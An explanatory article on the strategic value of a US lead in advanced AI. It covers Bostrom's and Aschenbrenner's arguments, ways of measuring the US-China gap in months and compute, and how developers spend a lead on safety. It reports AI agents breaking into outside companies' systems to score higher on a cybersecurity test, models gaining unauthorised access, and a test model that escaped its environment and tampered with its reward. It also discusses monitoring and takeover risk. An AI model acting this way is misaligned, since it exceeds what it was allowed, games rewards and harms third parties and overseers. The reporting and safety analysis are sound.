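# The strategic value of a lead in advanced AI: safety margins, nonproliferation, stability and bargaining power

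## What is a lead in AI, and what is it supposed to secure?

A lead in artificial intelligence is how far the developer or country with the most capable systems is ahead of the next. Since about 2024, some American analysts, officials and AI companies have argued that the United States should keep such a lead over China, and widen it if possible. They expect AI to reach superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond the human level at almost every intellectual task. They think whoever gets there well before the others can use the extra time to make the technology safe, keep it out of dangerous hands, prevent a war and bargain from strength. Critics answer that a large lead frightens the country behind, and that racing to keep it causes the dangers its supporters hope to avoid.

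### The basic terms

The *frontier* is the set of the most capable AI models that exist at a given time. The *leader* is the developer or country at the frontier, and the *follower* is the one closest behind. Who leads and who follows depends on whether the comparison is between companies or countries. For example, OpenAI might lead and Anthropic follow among companies, but both belong to the same leader, the United States, when countries are compared.

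A *capability lead* is the time between the leader reaching a level of performance and the follower reaching it. If an American model first passes a difficult test in January and a Chinese model first passes it in August, the American lead on that test is seven months. The lead may be different on another test, so any figure for it depends on what one measures.

A *compute lead* is the ratio between the two sides' stocks of AI computing power. A country with a million advanced chips has a compute lead of five to one over a country with 200,000 chips of the same kind. A given ratio does not correspond to a fixed number of months' lead, since a follower can make up for missing chips with better or copied methods. In a 2026 paper on American and Chinese prospects for 2028, Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models and says that democracies hold a substantial lead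 in it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in policies that protect that lead, since they also hold back its Chinese competitors.

The two remaining terms come from the Cold War. *Nonproliferation* means keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading to more states or to non-state groups such as terrorists. The IAEA's *Texts of Joint USA-USSR Statements Following the Summit Meeting in Washington, D.C* (1990) reproduces statements in which the two superpowers, though rivals, jointly opposed the spread of nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and the missiles that carry them. The equivalent for AI would be to keep a model that can help design a biological weapon from reaching a group that wants such a weapon.

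*Strategic stability* is a condition in which no major power has a strong reason to strike first or to rush its arms programme. In a June 1990 statement, held by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, the American and Soviet governments said that strategic stability meant removing incentives for a nuclear first strike, putting fewer warheads on each missile or bomber, and giving priority to weapons that could survive an attack. The standard example of such a weapon is a submarine that the enemy cannot find, since nobody gains by striking first if it will strike back.

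### A country's lead is not a company's lead

Much of the public discussion confuses a country's lead with a company's lead. Suppose company A, in the United States, reaches some level of capability on 1 January. Company B, also American, reaches it on 1 March, and the best Chinese company on 1 December. The United States then leads China by eleven months, but company A leads its nearest competitor by only two. If A stops for six months to work on safety, the United States stays ahead of China, but A falls four months behind B and may lose its customers and investors. B runs the same risk if it stops alone, so neither company can use the national lead for safety work unless the other stops too.

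Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that three to five companies in the United States and one in China could make frontier or near-frontier models. His count is old by now, but it shows how a country can be comfortably ahead while every company in it is in a tight race.

The national lead becomes a *safety margin* (time or resources that a developer can divert from capability to safety without being overtaken) only if something slows A and B together, such as an agreement, a law, or a single national project that absorbs them both. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to help build the means of slowing development should that become necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows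 for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone held back.

A company can still pause for a while on its own. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into outside companies' systems to score higher on a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. But a short halt after an accident is a much smaller step than a planned delay of half a year.

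### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

The idea that a lead in AI could let its holder dictate the future goes back to *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether a single AI project might get that far ahead. He called this position a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning that the project has technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The project could then set up a *singleton*, which Bostrom had defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

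A modest lead in AI could be enough to dominate rivals if capability grows fast enough. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group, gives Bostrom's reasoning. In the historical cases he looked at, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next, which is normally too little to dominate anyone. But the same lead matters more when the technology is moving faster. If capability doubles every *d* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the follower. For illustration, a six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable if the doubling time is a year, and 64 times as capable if it is a month. Bostrom thought something like the second case possible once AI systems begin to improve AI systems, a process often called an intelligence explosion. A project that starts its own explosion slightly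 later could then be hopelessly inferior on the day the first one finishes.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in a guest passage in Grace's summary that new technologies usually diffuse. A small group with an advantage tends to sell or license it, and the rest of the world, being much larger, overtakes the group. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, replied with a toy model. Each project either publishes or hoards its innovations, and can use its own hoard plus everything public. The project with the biggest hoard therefore has the most to work with, even if all the others together invent more, and its lead grows. Kokotajlo used the model to sketch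 how one project or nation might get between 0.3 and 3 years ahead. The result depends on hoarded innovations staying private, which theft, departing staff and copying all undermine.

Christiano's objection is weaker when the leader is a superpower, because a superpower starts with a large share of the world's resources and does not need a 10,000-fold jump. The version of the argument that later reached Washington had a superpower as the leader.

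Bostrom (2017) connected leads to safety in more detail in a later paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He argued that a tight race removes two options. The first is to pause. If, for example, a way of controlling the system takes six months of extra work after the AI itself is finished, a team that does the work loses the lead to a less careful one. The second is to run a safe but weaker system, such as one that is a hundred times slower than its unsafe equivalent. A frontrunner with a sizeable lead in technology or computing power has enough slack to do either.

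### Aschenbrenner's argument, step by step

Leopold Aschenbrenner turned these ideas into a case for American national policy in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). According to a course page at Aalborg University, he worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control superhuman AI, until the company fired him in April 2024, and he later founded an AI investment fund. The page describes his view as among the most hawkish in mainstream discussion of AI governance.

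1. **Superintelligence decides military power.** Aschenbrenner's evidence is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a technological edge of 20 to 30 years destroyed a numerically comparable Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and the Iraqis more than 3,000. He then supposes that superintelligence would squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each year of lead would then count for ten or more, so that two or three years would equal the gap of 1991, and he thinks the advantage would extend to finding and disabling a rival's nuclear weapons. The Gulf War is *empirical*. The tenfold compression, which does all the work, is a *forecast*.

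2. **A tight race removes caution.** With a lead of only two months, he writes, the United States would have no margin for safety and would rush through the intelligence explosion for fear that China would get through it first. Whether competitors cut corners under pressure is an *empirical* matter that one can study in other races; that these two governments would do so is a *forecast*. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had already doubted the general rule in *Superintelligence 28*, a later instalment of the reading group on Bostrom's book. He pointed out that customers may reward careful firms, and that work on safety and work on capability may help each other.

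3. **A lead of two years leaves room to spend part of it on safety.** Aschenbrenner's example is a delay of six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, to gain more assurance that the systems are under control. Alternatively, the leader could move a large share of its computing power to safety research. Taking six months out of twenty-four leaves a lead of eighteen. Taking six out of two leaves the former leader four months behind. The subtraction is sound as long as the follower does not speed up meanwhile. The rest is *forecast*: that about six months is the right order of delay, and that a leader with time to spare would use it this way.

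4. **A clear lead lets the leader set the terms of nonproliferation.** Aschenbrenner dismisses a treaty between equals, because either side could break out of it and win within months. Once the United States is plainly going to win, he expects China to accept an American offer of a share in the benefits and non-interference in its affairs. His precedent is nuclear nonproliferation, where countries got help with civilian nuclear power in return for forgoing the bomb. The precedent is an *empirical* claim about history, and China's consent is a *forecast*.

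All four rest on a value judgement, that it is better for an American-led group of democracies to hold such power than for the Chinese Communist Party. Aschenbrenner's reasons include the party's record of repression and the capacity of free societies to correct their mistakes, but measuring chips or models could not settle the question. He also needs one more empirical premise, that China is close enough to be a threat. He based it on China's progress in chipmaking, its speed in building power plants, and security at American companies that he considered too poor to protect their secrets from theft.

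Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, divides the case for racing in a similar way, into four claims that its advocates usually treat as one: that a decisive AI is possible, that it would be good for the United States to have it first, that the United States can build it soon enough, and that trying is the best policy even after rivals react. The last claim does not follow from the others, because a country can end a race stronger than its rival and still be worse off than if nobody had raced. Mateusz also doubts that great superiority is enough to impose one's will, and cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. That is a problem for step 4 in particular, since a country with a lead may win battles and still fail to gain consent.

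The argument still spread quickly. In October 2024, Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* made a related case for a coalition of democracies with military superiority. In November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence.

### Four benefits that can conflict

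Taken together, these writers expect four things from a lead. It gives *safety*, because the leader can afford to slow down. It helps *nonproliferation*, because fewer actors hold the dangerous capability and the leader can police its spread. It maintains *stability*, because a rival with no hope of winning has no reason to race or fight. It gives *leverage*, because the leader has something that others want or fear.

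Safety, nonproliferation, stability and bargaining power all depend on the same lead, so using it for one can leave less for the others. A leader that uses six months of its lead for safety work has six fewer months to bargain with. One that shares its technology in return for cooperation gives up some control over where that technology goes.

Stability is the hardest of these goals to reconcile with the others. In Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between the great powers more stable. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the racers' own premise and reach the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence can disable a nuclear arsenal, it destroys the survivable weapons on which stability has rested since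 the Cold War. A rival that sees this coming has a motive for a *preventive attack*, which means attacking now because it expects to be weaker later. Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions: the rival does not understand what is at stake, the leader keeps its project secret, or the rival believes it can still win. They think secrecy is probably impossible at the scale required, and ignorance contradicts the reason for racing. The remaining exception requires a close race, which Aschenbrenner's two-year lead is supposed to prevent.

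## How large is the American lead, and how is it measured?

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on an American lead of about two years. At the end of 2026 the usual estimate is six or seven months, counting only released models. The United States is much further ahead in computing power, with perhaps 9 to 16 times as much as China. Both estimates depend heavily on the method, and several well-known comparisons put the best Chinese models almost level with the best American ones.

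### The lead in months

Many estimates of the American lead in months come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates from 37 tests, or *benchmarks*. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. A Chinese model's lag is how long before its release an American model first reached the same score.

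Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. American companies built every model at the frontier in that period. In November 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

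The strongest Chinese model of the summer was Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Its ECI score is 157.3, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed on 5 March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind. But the score's 90% confidence interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7. American models passed the lower bound in December 2025 and the upper bound in April 2026, so the true lag could be about three to seven months.

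Companies also release models only every few weeks or months, so a Chinese score usually falls between two American ones. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that the measured lead then depends on whether one counts from the American model just above or the one just below. For example, DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, scored 139.7. OpenAI had released o1, which scored 142.7, five weeks earlier, and o1-mini, which scored 136.6, four months earlier. R1 was therefore either five weeks or four months behind. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each side's results and measure the distance between the lines.

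Even within one institute, the estimated lag depends on the rule for "caught up." In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) looked at open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and which include most of the leading Chinese models. They found an average lag of four months since January 2026, or six under a stricter rule. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is nearly seven months of progress at the recent pace.

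All of these estimates measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is today. *How far behind are open models?* distinguishes this from the question of when the follower will reach the leader's present level. The answer to that second question would be more useful to a government, but nobody can measure it until the follower reaches that level.

### Private tests and unreleased models

There are two reasons to think that the American lead is larger than the ECI suggests.

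Chinese models do worse on questions they cannot have seen. Havard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, compared results on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, with results on private ones. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, he found a lag of four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones. He thinks Chinese companies may be training their models to do well on the public tests, possibly without meaning to. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated a similar lag of about eight months. A commenter in an online discussion of that study, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, objected that American models did best on benchmarks that only the American government can run. The objection is fair, but Tveit Ihle does not share the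 government's stake in the result and found a similar lag.

Chinese companies do not seem to exaggerate their results more than American companies do. SPAR, a research programme, compared 194 company-reported scores with independent measurements of the same models. The companies' scores were 5 percentage points too high on average, with no significant difference between the two countries.

The other reason is that the ECI dates each model from its public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out, so it adds two months to the American lead. The two months are its author's personal estimate, but the effect is real. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, only to selected partners,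 and the ECI table does not include it.

### Why some comparisons find the two countries almost level

In April 2026, Stanford University's AI Index Report put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, Caixin Global (2026) reported. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3%. Yet in June David Sacks, until recently the White House's chief adviser on AI, still spoke of a lead of six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

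These claims can all be true of the same models, because a small difference in score can take a long time to close. When Stanford's report came out, the best Chinese model on the ECI, GLM-5.1, scored 150.9 points, and the best American model, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 158.6. The Chinese score was only 5% lower, but the gap of nearly 8 points equaled six to seven months of progress at the pace since late 2024. The percentage means little, since it depends on where the scale starts. If every score were 100 points lower, the same gap would be 13%.

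Saturated tests make models look closer than they are. A test is *saturated* when the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer distinguish them. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test in which Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven American and Chinese models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most of them produced one that worked perfectly, but Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99 and Kimi K3 cost $11.91. For this task, a shop owner could reasonably treat the two as equal and buy the cheaper one. The test could not have revealed an American advantage at the harder tasks that matter to the strategic argument, such as finding unknown flaws in software.

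The choice of benchmark can affect the measured gap more than any change in the models. SPAR found in March 2026 that the gap varied almost fivefold with the metric. In early September, the best open-weight model was only three points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. By November, Tom's Hardware reported 65 points for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, a gap of 18 points, or 28%. The gap grew partly because of new American models and partly because Artificial Analysis had added tests that Chinese models do worse on, including one of how often a model makes things up. Readers cannot separate the two effects using the published totals, so they cannot conclude that the American lead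 grew sixfold in the autumn.

The measured lead also depends on when models are compared. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, describes the gap between open and closed models as moving in cycles, in which one company jumps ahead and the others work out what it did and catch up. The two countries will appear nearly even just after a strong Chinese release and far apart just after an American one. An average over a year or more is therefore a better guide than any single ranking, and the average lead has stayed at several months.

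### The lead in computing power

The compute lead is larger, and estimates of it vary more. Some of the people who publish them have a policy to defend. In May 2026 Anthropic's *2028* (2026) used a ratio of 11 to 1 to argue for tighter export controls. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours use ratios of 9 to 1 and 16 to 1 to argue that the United States can afford to slow down. The think tank RAND had earlier published national shares in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). The figures compare different things:

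| US to China | Source | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 1 | RAND | National shares of all AI compute (77% and 12%), May 2025 |
| 9 to 1 | Parrack | The two countries' AI compute, October 2026 |
| 3.5 to 1 | Parrack | One leading American lab and one Chinese counterpart |
| 11 to 1 | Anthropic, citing another study | A forecast of national compute if the US restricts China's access further |
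| 16 to 1 | ChinaTalk, citing the Institute for Progress | Compute available to the top labs, including what Chinese labs rent abroad |
| 50 to 1 | 80,000 Hours | Compute that each country produces |

The estimates differ partly because they have different dates, and American companies have been building data centres much faster than Chinese companies have. RAND's figure is a year and a half old. The 11 to 1 ratio depends on a policy that the United States had not adopted when Anthropic cited it, so it is not a measurement.

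The ratio also depends on who is counted. The 16 to 1 ratio compares the two countries' leading AI companies, although 80,000 Hours gives the same number for the countries as a whole. It is higher than Parrack's 9 to 1 even though it includes rented chips, which reduce the American advantage. Between single companies, the ratio is only about 3.5 to 1, presumably because the American total is divided among more companies.

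The largest differences between estimates come from how they count chips that China uses but does not make. Chinese companies can buy some American chips legally, and this year they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits. Smugglers bring in others. The biggest channel is renting, which lets Chinese companies use Nvidia's best chips in data centres in Malaysia or Singapore. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute to come from American chips by the end of 2027.

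An American lead of 50 to 1 in the production of computing power can become 16 to 1 in use. As a rough example, suppose China makes one unit of computing power and the United States makes 50. If Chinese chips provide a third of what China uses, the other two units must come from American chips. That gives China three units and leaves the United States with 48, a ratio of 16 to 1. Smuggled chips are the hardest to count, so any total that includes them is uncertain.

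The United States has 16 times China's computing power but is only half a year ahead. One reason, according to RAND, is that American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models and much of the rest to serve customers. A Chinese company can therefore keep up in the quality of its best model by concentrating its compute on training, while falling far behind in how many people it can serve and how many experiments it can run.

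The other reason is that each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. ChinaTalk reports that the Institute for Progress estimates a compute ratio of 16 to 1 should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that copying from American models explains much of the difference between that figure and the observed lead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling would be worth a little over three months. The disagreement between 9 to 1 and 16 to 1 therefore matters less than it appears to, because at that rate it amounts to less than three months of lead.

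### The lead of one American company over another

No American company leads its domestic competitors by a margin comparable to the national lead. Epoch AI's ECI table lists 13 successive record-holding models from September 2024 to June 2026, ten from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. First place changed hands between companies five times. Google held it for 16 days from March 2025 and for 23 days from November. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, it was less than one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, well within the margin of error.

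OpenAI also held first place for about seven months in 2025 and for six months starting that December, but its competitors were close behind for most of that time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about two months behind OpenAI by the same method that puts Kimi K3 four months behind. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, was just under three months behind. Both gaps are much shorter than the six-month delay in Aschenbrenner's example.

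The national comparison also hides large differences among American companies. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only American companies with models that had higher ECI scores. Kimi K3 scored higher than every model from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, though some of the margins were small.

### What a lead in months means when progress speeds up

How large a capability gap each month of lead represents depends on how fast AI is improving. At about 15 ECI points a year, which is close to the recent pace, a lead of 6.5 months is about 8 points (15 × 6.5 ÷ 12). If progress then doubled to 30 points a year, for instance because AI systems did more of the research, the same 8 points would be only about 3 months. The capability gap between American and Chinese models would be unchanged, but China could close it in half the time.

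Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate for models without this ability was 6 points a year. An 8-point lead therefore equals about seven months at the new pace, compared with 16 months at the old one.

If China mainly copies, reproducing each American advance 6.5 months later however fast the advances come, then doubling the speed of progress leaves the lead at 6.5 months but widens the capability gap from 8 points to 16. Bostrom's claim that a few months could be decisive depends on this kind of delay. The lead in months may therefore hold steady while the capability gap grows, or fall while the gap stays the same.

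This is a problem for any policy that fixes a lead in months, because the same number of months could mean a comfortable advantage or an enormous one. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. At 15 points a year, that lead would be 15 to 30 points. At double the speed, it would be 30 to 60 points. By comparison, the whole advance from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was about 36 points.

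A minimum lead would be just as hard to apply. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and no one had a clear answer. Suppose the law let American companies slow down as long as the country stayed six months ahead. In July 2026, a regulator using the ECI would have found a lead of a little over four months and forbidden a slowdown, while one using the private tests would have found a lead of eight to ten months and allowed it. Adding ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models would have put the ECI figure just above six months. A workable rule would have to specify the test, the models that count and the margin of error, and someone would have to revise it whenever the pace changed.

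tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, have a more basic objection. Every measurement so far comes from a period in which American companies were going almost as fast as they could, and Chinese companies were using American chips and learning from American models. For a decision about slowing down, they argue, one needs to know what the gap would become if the United States slowed, and today's lag does not answer that.

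## What would a lead be spent on, and do developers spend it?

A developer that is ahead can use its lead for longer testing, more safety research, a later release or tighter security. People who plan for dangerous AI would like months or years for this work. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work for safety, usually for a month or less. They did so after accidents, bad test results and newly found faults in their own systems, and neither gave its lead as the reason.

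### The trade-off between speed and safety

A developer has limited computing power, staff and time, so using more of them for safety leaves less for making its models more capable. Suppose a company is two months ahead of its nearest competitor. If it moves all its resources from capability work to safety, the competitor catches up after two months. If it moves only a fifth, and its progress slows by a fifth, its lead shrinks by 0.2 months every month and lasts ten months. Either way, it does the same amount of safety work before the competitor catches up, equal to two months of the whole company's effort.

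The second option probably uses up less of the lead than this, because research has diminishing returns. The Institute for Progress's estimate for the United States and China implies that each doubling of computing power adds a little over three months of lead. At that rate, a company that permanently gave up a fifth of its capability compute would lose about one month of lead in total, not 0.2 months every month. The estimate is for countries, so it is only a rough guide to companies, but it suggests that devoting a steady share of compute to safety uses up much less of the lead than a full stop.

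Diminishing returns also give a leader a reason to be more careful than a follower. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, argues that a more capable developer gains less from each further step and so should spend more on safety. The paper adds that the effect is weak in practice.

### What a lead can buy

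The most obvious use of a lead is to test a model for longer before releasing it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, its next flagship model, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. About three and a half weeks later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level and judged the safeguards good enough for release. In one test, an older model without its usual safeguards tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI credits several long-running research programmes for the improvement, so it did not come from the extra weeks alone.

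More testing does not always find the problem. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of such severe *misalignment* (behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions).

A developer can also give more of its computing power to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models for dangerous behaviour takes about 20% as much computing power as running those models. Unlike a pause, this use of computing power is permanent, and it grows with the number of models at work.

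A developer can also use a lead to repair its training process. In *reinforcement learning*, a model practises tasks in artificial environments and receives a reward when it succeeds. If an environment has a flaw, the model may learn to get the reward by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company froze all changes to its training environments for about a month in April. The company rebuilt the system behind them and found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using.

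To see what happens without such repairs, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. None of the company's public models behaved as badly in the same simulations. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its precautions work, but the experiment is some of the best evidence that a month spent on safety can make a model safer.

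Delaying a release reduces a company's sales but not necessarily its capability, since it can go on using the model in its own research. Delay therefore uses up less of a lead than any other way of slowing down. But it does nothing to prevent accidents inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services in July were still in testing at OpenAI.

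Tightening security can take months. Beginning in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and stopped work on most new features. Most teams met the company's targets by early summer. OpenAI said in August that its own security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But tighter security can offset part of this loss by making it harder for competitors to steal the models and methods on which the lead depends.

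### The safety tax

The *safety tax* is the extra cost of building an AI system safely. If a company spends $100 million on capability and needs another $10 million to make the result safe, the tax is 10%. Competitors that do not pay it can move faster or charge less, so a company facing a high tax needs a larger lead.

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* describes how the tax can change as a technology becomes more capable. The tax is *S*/*C*, where *C* is the total investment in capability and *S* is the total investment in safety needed to avert the danger at that level, both measured in the same unit, such as dollars or researcher-months. Some problems have a solution that takes little further investment to apply once someone has found it. For example, builders can keep using fire-resistant materials as buildings get much larger. *S* then stops rising while *C* continues to grow,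 and the tax falls towards zero. Other problems never go away. Computer security needs more and more investment because each advance in computing gives attackers new openings.

Cotton-Barratt expects most technologies to fall between these extremes. The tax rises to a peak while the main problem is unsolved, then drops to a lower level that lasts indefinitely. For AI, he thinks the peak will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

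A lead is most useful at that peak. Suppose a company has put 100 researcher-years into capability and 10 into safety, and its next model would need 30 for safety. If the company has 100 researchers and moves them all to safety, they need about two and a half months to make up the missing 20 researcher-years. If its lead were only two months, it would lose first place before they finished. The delay could be longer, since some experiments take the same time however many people work on them.

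But nobody knows how high the peak is. Cotton-Barratt notes that safety is a matter of degree, and that each level of acceptable risk has its own curve. When people understand a problem poorly, as they may with AI, the curves lie far apart. A tax of 10% might then leave very little risk or a great deal, and a company could not tell which until it had done much of the work.

The tax may be lower if companies can concentrate it on dangerous actions. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* gives the example of a safety measure that makes an action 100 times as expensive but raises the total cost by only about 10%, because the company applies it to just 0.1% of actions. To do this, the company has to know which actions are dangerous. OpenAI's monitoring works in a similar way. Cheap detectors check everything, and more expensive AI investigators look only at suspicious cases. The monitoring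 still adds about 20%.

### Why a late month may be worth more than an early one

A month of safety work may achieve more just before AI becomes dangerous than it would have years earlier. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, and a co-author argue for saving most of a lead until then, in a plan that *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises. They imagine a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months.

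Their main reason is that AI systems will by then do much of the safety research. If these systems triple its speed, a one-month pause produces as much research as three months would have before. Researchers can also study the powerful systems that pose the danger, instead of guessing from weaker ones. The plan is to stop when AI systems are capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research from people, provided that people could trust them. The company would then use most of its lead to make them trustworthy, and keep some in reserve to give them time to develop their own successors safely.

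Josh Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) similarly advises an imaginary responsible developer to scale up quickly until AI is meaningfully accelerating AI research.

Waiting is also dangerous, because a model close to the threshold may already be able to escape control. Greenblatt and his co-author accept some extra risk of this in exchange for more time later. They also expect that real companies will tend to pass the threshold without stopping. If progress has sped up by then, each month of delay also gives up more capability than it would have earlier.

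Some work takes too long to leave for a short pause at the end. Anthropic needed about a month to rebuild its training environments and much longer to improve its security. A company that started both during a final one-month pause would be overtaken before it finished. A late pause therefore depends on a lot of preparation, and the plan starts with a preparation phase that Greenblatt and his co-author think is already under way.

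### How much lead planners ask for

The best-known estimates come from Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. Each plan assumes a different amount of political will, and therefore a different amount of time:

| Plan | Who acts | What is available for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years of lead |
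| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months of lead |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited amount of compute |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, but he recommends working mainly on Plans C and D.

The United States as a whole currently leads China by six or seven months, which is roughly enough for Plan C but well short of the one to three years in Plan B. The leading American company often leads the next by less than three months, which is near the bottom of the range for Plan C.

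The months in Plan C are the time a leading company might have available, and no one has shown that any particular safety problem takes between two and nine months to solve. The risk percentages are one researcher's judgement. They also do not isolate the effect of time, because Plan A has both more years and much more cooperation than Plan E, so a reader cannot use them to calculate how much an extra month would reduce the risk.

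The later roadmap is more pessimistic about a short lead. Greenblatt and his co-author write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows their version of Plan C. They call the document a very rough draft. They also consider solutions that would need far more time, such as copying human minds into computers so that people could think as fast as the AI systems. They guess, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years of enormous effort after fairly powerful AI exists.

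AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends the longest delay in the range, with the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. It presents this as what should happen, not as a forecast. No plausible lead is long enough to allow a ten-year delay, so it would depend on an agreement.

### Anthropic's promise to pause if it is far enough ahead

Anthropic's own rules link caution to a lead. Its earlier policy committed it to adequate safeguards for its models regardless of what competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced that commitment with promises that depend on what competitors do.

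The first promise applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic defines such a model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

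The second promise applies when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, in which case Anthropic will delay until its own measures match theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, the situation Aschenbrenner feared most.

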